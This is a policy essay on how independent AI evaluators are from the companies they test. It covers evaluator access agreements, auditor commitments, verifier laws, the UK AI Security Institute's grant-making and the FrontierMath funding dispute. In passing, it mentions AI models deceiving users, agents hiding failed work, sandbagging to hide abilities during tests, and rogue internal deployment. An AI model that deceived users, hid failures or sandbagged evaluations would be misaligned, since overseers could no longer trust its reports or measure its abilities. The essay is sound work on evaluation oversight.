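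Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Suppose Transluce finds that the newest internal model deceives its users twice as often as the released one. The board's safety committee would get the unredacted report, but the public would not see that finding. This is a serious gap, because the rogue deployment METR was concerned about involved agents working inside the companies.

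Apollo's agreement is stronger on one point, because OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. But embarrassing facts about a company are usually confidential too, so OpenAI will often have a legitimate reason to request a removal that also spares it embarrassment. Apollo's best protection is its right to tell readers how removals affected its conclusions. Both groups negotiated rights of this kind, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused. A fund could require the same from every evaluator it supports, since this costs almost nothing and exposes no trade secrets.

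Critics compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-like", but plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

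The restriction on conversations may matter more than it seems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem. All three former employees think the November terms retreat from Altman's promise. They know the company well, though they have a dispute with it.

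Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can set different terms for each group. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is sound. When each evaluator negotiates alone, the company can offer the best access to whoever asks the least awkward questions, and standard terms would prevent this.

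An evaluator's financial ties to a company can go beyond fees, as Goodfire's case shows. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to a company it evaluates could gain far more from the sale than from any evaluation contract, so disclosure rules should cover takeover talks as well as payments.

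OpenAI selected all four evaluators, provides the computing for at least some of the work and controls access to everything they examine. The agreements are still useful because they will let outsiders see training records and internal tests that they have rarely seen. METR can also set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. But a company offers these terms when nobody else has the power to choose the evaluators, provide their computing or control their access.

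### Auditors by 31 December

The evaluators' bargaining position may soon improve. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each promised on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to set up its own team to check that its models are safe. They should have minimum internal standards for controlling their models by the end of January, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

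Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 30 December, before the auditor has seen anything. The companies will also hire the auditors, which is the first arrangement in the table at the start of this section. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has already said that its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord.

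Four weeks is too little time to set up a pool, but it is enough for evaluators to agree on minimum terms. Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If the best-known evaluators all refused to work below such a standard, companies would find it harder to shop around for weaker terms. They could turn to a consultancy with less expertise, but everyone could see that they had done so. Evaluators could also limit their first contracts to a year, so that a pool could later take over choosing and paying them.

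### Laws that let developers choose

Several American laws and bills would require or reward outside verification, and most let the developer choose the verifier. The best known, California's SB 813, would have protected AI developers from some lawsuits over harm if they met standards set by a private organisation that the state's attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in the 2026 session, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

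Supporters of this approach argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. The Institute for Law & AI objects that verifiers would compete for the developers' business. Suppose the legal protection offered by a bill like SB 813 is worth $50 million to a developer, which has a 60% chance of being certified by a strict verifier and a 95% chance with a lenient one. The lenient verifier is then worth $17.5 million more to the developer, which is probably far more than either would charge. The state could withdraw a bad verifier's accreditation, but Gujarat's regulator had a similar power, and 29% of audits there still falsely reported compliance.

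Other states have gone further than California. Connecticut passed a pilot that lets it approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which from January 2028 will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits each year and publish summaries. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require annual compliance audits of large developers and make the very largest retain an independent verifier, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A small amendment to any of these could let the government assign the auditor from an approved list, which would move it from the first arrangement to the second. The developer would still pay, so this would cost taxpayers little.

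The Institute for Law & AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer has to pay for accidents, so it should want an accurate assessment of the risk. This would probably work well for moderate losses, such as a series of thefts by AI agents, but it would work less well for a catastrophe. An insurer with $5 billion can't lose more than that, whether an accident costs $10 billion or $500 billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Koivula and Tlaie also expect insurers to struggle with risks that could affect many customers at once. Insurance could therefore pay for many routine inspections, while a public body or pool covered the largest dangers.

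### When a company can still close the door

An evaluator that takes no company money may still need the company's permission to work. Critics of pooled payment can cite METR's investigators, who accepted no fee for examining the Hugging Face attack but worried that a harsh report would make companies less willing to invite outsiders in. If access is the main constraint, changing who pays might do little to free evaluators from company influence, even if it makes them look independent.

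The objection is right that money can't remove an evaluator's dependence on companies for access, but that dependence is much worse when the evaluator also relies on the same company for pay. Suppose two evaluators each have an income of $10 million, and a company denies both of them access after critical reports. The first got $6 million of its income from that company, so it may have to dismiss more than half of its staff. The second gets all of its income from a pool, so although it loses a project, it can tell the public why, move its staff to evaluating another company, and still afford to publish the next critical report.

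A pool can also make evaluators less dependent on companies for access by holding the right of access itself. Each company would sign a three-year agreement to admit any qualified evaluator the pool assigned and to provide a stated minimum of access to models, records and interviews. A company that disliked a report could no longer punish the evaluator by inviting a different group next time. It would have to accept another independent evaluator from the pool or publicly break its agreement.

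Examining several companies together helps for a similar reason, since a company that refuses when its competitors have agreed draws attention. For its report on early 2026, METR asked each participant for the same kinds of access, and it plans to repeat the exercise periodically rather than wait for product launches. Participants still approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so a joint exercise helps evaluators gain access more than it helps them publish their findings.

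Better technology can remove some of companies' reasons for refusing outside tests. In August 2026, AVERI reported testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, inside a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner. Google couldn't see the test questions, and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing needed, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and checking code. The method isn't fully independent yet, because Google's own services helped confirm that the enclave was working properly and the parties couldn't inspect all of the code. Google also received the results privately, and nobody published a score. Even when an enclave would protect its secrets, a company can still refuse a test or refuse to let an evaluator interview its employees.

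The strongest remedy is to make the company need the report. A factory in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, so it gained nothing by shutting every auditor out. Financial auditors have a related power to withhold their opinion when a company doesn't show them enough evidence. A government could require a completed evaluation for its AI contracts and treat a finding of "insufficient access" as a failure, so that a company that refused to open its records would lose the sale.

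## When evaluation organisations fund research

A government that required an evaluation before buying an AI system would depend heavily on whoever designed the tests. Some organisations that design tests also fund other people's research. They therefore influence what researchers work on and later, through their tests, whose work looks successful.

Suppose an evaluator has a good test of whether AI agents hide failed work when they write code, but no such test for agents that do scientific research. Agents hide failures in 20% of tasks of each kind, and the evaluator funds two teams to reduce the problem. The first team's method cuts the rate to 4% in coding but leaves it at 20% in research. The second team's method cuts both rates to 10%. On the evaluator's test, the first method looks better because it leaves less than half the rate of hidden failures that the second does. But if agents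 split their tasks equally between coding and research, the overall rate is 12% with the first method and 10% with the second. The evaluator may still decline to renew the second team's funding, and later applicants will learn to aim at the coding test.

An evaluator also has reasons to avoid funding research that could discredit its methods. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that people can prompt or train a model to hide a particular ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Research on sandbagging might show that a test the evaluator has used for years is easy to fool, and the evaluator would then have to tell ministers that some of its past reports could be wrong. It might reject a proposal for such research even when acting in good faith, because its staff, like other reviewers, will tend to favour the methods they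 know.

### What testers know

There is still a good case for evaluators funding research. People who test models every week know which measurements are missing because they keep needing them. A team that has just spent a month failing to measure whether a model can sabotage research can describe the problem precisely to applicants, while a foundation might learn about it from a paper a year later.

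Evaluators can also judge whether a new test would be usable. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop tests: a public institute can do it alone, work with contractors, give grants to outsiders, or leave it to AI companies. They think grants bring in more groups and leave more room for experiments, but with less quality control and less public accountability. An institute that will run the test can reduce the quality problem, since it knows what a test needs to work on the next model. As a condition of the grant, a funder can also ask grantees to explain in detail how they built the test, since interpreting a result can depend on those details.

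All of this is reasoning rather than evidence. Nobody seems to have compared the tests evaluators pay for with those other funders pay for.

### The AI Security Institute's two jobs

Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' models, which requires their cooperation, and runs the Alignment Project partly with their money. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) said the Institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. The companies whose models it tests include OpenAI and Anthropic, which both support the Project.

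Some safeguards separate the institute's evaluation work from its research funding. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals for the Project, and OpenAI promised not to influence selection. The institute gets most of its own budget from taxpayers. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 5% of the extra £120 million that the government promised the institute in October 2026, so the institute could afford to lose it.

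The first grants are also some evidence against the worry that evaluators fund only work like their own. The UK AI Security Institute highlighted three of the 60 projects. One uses the economics of incentives to design rules for AI systems, and another tries to make the outcome of training more predictable. Neither has much to do with the institute's model tests. This evidence is limited, though, because the institute chose the examples and neither project could show that those tests are wrong.

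Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the whole institute, not only of its grants programme, so his role didn't separate testing from grant-making. The institute's announcement of the grants explains how it judged proposals but doesn't describe any barrier between the staff who test a donor's models and the staff who take its money. Without one, testers finishing a damaging report on OpenAI's newest model might know that the grants team was asking OpenAI for another £5.6 million that week, and that their report could leave the Project with about 12 fewer grants to award. The grants team might also avoid funding a project that would annoy a company whose models the testers need.

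Access is probably a bigger problem than money, because taxpayers can replace a company's funding but can't supply its models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee the institute access to new models before release. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October Narayan announced that Britain had regained early access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long this would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any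 outcome". Anthropic had earlier not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute and hadn't told it why.

The committee wants Parliament to create a regulator, separate from the institute, that could demand independent checks of safety claims and stop a model's release. It also wants developers of high-risk systems to give independent evaluators meaningful access, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would still both test models and award grants, but these roles would conflict less because a company legally required to admit testers couldn't shut them out to punish the institute for an unwelcome grant.

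A public evaluator can also face pressure from its own government. Officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, an independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If such a centre gave grants, a politician could influence both its tests and research agenda through the same few officials.

### FrontierMath

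Epoch AI is much smaller than the AI Security Institute, but it has also paid outsiders to build the tests it uses. In 2024 it commissioned mathematicians to write very hard problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark of AI models' mathematical ability. After the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, Epoch AI approached several possible funders, and OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical help.

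Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see all the problems, and all the solutions except those to a "holdout" set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. It also needed OpenAI's permission to say publicly that OpenAI was involved.

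Before announcing FrontierMath in November 2024, Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's support but didn't get it in time, so the announcement didn't mention OpenAI. Permission came in December, just before OpenAI presented its o3 model, which solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a supporter, but didn't say that the company owned the problems and had most of the answers.

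Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was paying for their work, partly because the contract stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public. But Epoch AI later acknowledged that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Some heard this, though Epoch AI didn't systematically tell everyone.

In January 2025 a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wide attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a non-negotiable part of the deal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, he also said that OpenAI's agreement not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. An OpenAI employee said the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

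That may well be true, and there is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. But outsiders had no good way to check. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout set when it published its clarification, after OpenAI had announced o3's score.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to announce both publicly without being asked. It also contacted existing contributors individually. It has kept working with OpenAI and lists two OpenAI contracts for 2026, one to audit FrontierMath's data and one for a verifier for FrontierMath: Open Problems. Schmidt Sciences paid for the pilot of that newer set. Open problems have a clear advantage as test questions because no sponsor can have the answers in advance.

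### Why ownership matters more than the size of the grant

An evaluator's income might consist of $5 million from a foundation, given without conditions, and $200,000 from an AI company for a new test whose questions the company owns. The company provides less than 4% of the evaluator's income, so its payment would not stand out in any measure of donor concentration. Yet the foundation can only stop giving, while the company can study the answers, keep the questions from its rivals, and refuse to let other researchers check them for mistakes. The company keeps these powers for as long as people use the test, even if it never funds the evaluator again.

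A company that has the answers to a test can benefit without training on them. Its engineers can see which kinds of problem their model fails and collect similar ones. They can also compare two versions of a model on the test and keep the one that scores higher. Both are normal engineering, but a rival that has never seen the test can't do the same, and they make the company's score a poor guide to how its model will handle new problems.

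A holdout set helps to catch this, but 50 problems are too few to catch it reliably. Suppose a model solves 62 (about 25%) of the 250 problems whose answers its developer has. If it solves only five (10%) of the other 50, the gap is suspicious, because chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction less than 2% of the time. If it solves nine (18%), chance would do so about 20% of the time, so the developer's advantage could go unnoticed.

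OpenAI also receives the questions in the holdout set, though not their solutions, and a rich company could hire mathematicians to solve them. Any developer can see a question once a tester sends it to a model running on the developer's machines, unless the test takes place in something like AVERI's secure enclave. An evaluator therefore needs to replace some of its questions regularly, which is hard if it has to find a new sponsor each time.

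In fairness to Epoch AI, FrontierMath might not exist without OpenAI's money. OpenAI also supported the holdout set and allowed Epoch AI to publish scores for any model. A better contract would have given OpenAI much the same benefits without access to the answers.

### The companies' own standards body

Who controls a test will matter much more if companies set up a shared body to write tests for the whole industry. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one that would vet the most advanced models before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, and expected most of the money to come from industry. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Google and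 Anthropic, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* in The Straits Times.

As of early December 2026, the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, doesn't appear to have launched. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to start it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The White House met the three companies and other signers of its AI accord on 3 December. CNA's report of the meeting covered auditors and internal controls but didn't mention the new body.

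*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They now plan to set up the authority without federal oversight. The comparison with FINRA therefore somewhat overstates how closely the authority would be supervised, because FINRA answers to the SEC, which must approve its rules.

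*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's summary of The Information's report, describes four planned functions for the AI safety organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working to set up. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The three companies haven't decided whether it would also test models itself. The organisation would set the benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably fall outside the first round, but the rules could cover them later.

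For now, a working group from three companies is deciding what the body will test and whom it will cover. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He competes with them, so he has an interest in making that accusation, but he is right to ask who writes the rules. A company that owned or had studied the benchmark that defined "frontier" could influence which of its competitors had to pay for an evaluation.

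The working group's list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes of METR, although the group hasn't formally approached everyone on it. She knows a great deal about what current tests miss. But an adviser who also runs an evaluation organisation could end up helping to write a standard that its methods already meet, and she should withdraw from such decisions.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that early design choices would determine whether such a regulator worked. At a minimum, the founding companies shouldn't hold a majority on the committee that picks the tests, and they shouldn't see test questions their competitors can't.

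### Has evaluation served the companies?

Some critics think better rules for evaluators would not address the main problem. They argue that testing is useful only if someone has to act on the results, and that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to delay or restrict a model. They also say that evaluators draw talent and money away from campaigns for regulation, and that companies can choose which evaluators get access and then cite the tests as proof that they are being careful. People also move back and forth between evaluators and AI companies, so evaluators may share the companies' assumptions. On this view, an evaluator that gives grants makes things worse by spreading those assumptions to universities.

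Evaluators and their defenders reply that some laws already exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that legislators will find it easier to require tests if competent testers are already at work. They also say that movement between regulators and industry is normal wherever few people have the skills. The Commons committee's report supports the point about testers, because it used the AI Security Institute's expertise as a reason to give Britain legal powers over AI. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that testing replaces regulation.

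The report also supports the critics, since it found that nothing obliges a company to act when the institute's assessment of a model is less favourable than the company's own. METR's Barnes once said she wouldn't call her organisation's early work, much of it done under confidentiality agreements, meaningful oversight. The critics seem right that little has followed from most tests so far. Their claim that the field would be better off without the tests seems less convincing, because a campaign for stricter rules would be weaker without evidence of what the models can do.

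An evaluator that makes grants can take the criticism seriously without accepting all of it. Someone who believes that testing can never show a powerful model to be safe is unlikely to apply to a programme that asks for better tests. The evaluator could invite such people to make their case in detail, and have reviewers from outside the testing field judge their proposals.

### Rules for an evaluator that gives grants

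An evaluator should have separate staff and budgets for testing and for grants. The people who negotiate access to a company's models shouldn't also ask the company for donations, and losing a donor shouldn't affect the testing budget. In a £10 million programme, three dedicated grants staff at £100,000 each would cost 3% of the money. An evaluator with only 15 employees can't really keep the two functions separate, so it should let another organisation run the grants.

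When an evaluation organisation funds research, people outside it should select the projects. Its testers can publish a list of the measurements they lack and tell reviewers whether a proposed test would be practical, but they shouldn't score proposals. Reviewers then get most of the benefit of the testers' knowledge, and it is much harder for testers to reject research for threatening their own work.

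The evaluator should also reserve some money, perhaps a tenth, for attempts to break its own methods. With £1 million it could pay ten teams £100,000 each to look for faults in its tests, in full whatever they found. If the teams found nothing, the tests might be excellent or the teams might not have looked hard enough. One way to tell is to plant a few known faults. If the teams find four of five planted faults and eight real ones, they are finding about 80% of faults, which suggests that there are about ten real ones and two are still undiscovered. The estimate works only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, so someone outside the testing team should design them.

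Finally, the evaluator should settle who owns the questions and publish the terms before anyone writes one.

| Term | FrontierMath's 300 problems | A better default |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | OpenAI | The evaluator, or a university that holds the questions for it |
| Who has the solutions | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for all but 50 | Only the owner and the people who run the test |
| Who can let other researchers check them | OpenAI, in writing | The owner, under the same rules for everyone |
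| Promise not to train on them | Verbal | Written and public |
| When contributors learn who is paying | Many learned after they had done the work | Before they agree to take part |
| Who decides whether to name the sponsor | OpenAI | Nobody, because the evaluator always names it |

A company may refuse to pay for questions it can't keep. The evaluator can then offer to commission two sets of similar difficulty. The company would own the first and could use it for any purpose, including training. The evaluator would own the second, show it to no developer before testing, and publish scores only from that set. If each question cost $2,000 to write and check, a second set of 300 would add $600,000 to the price.
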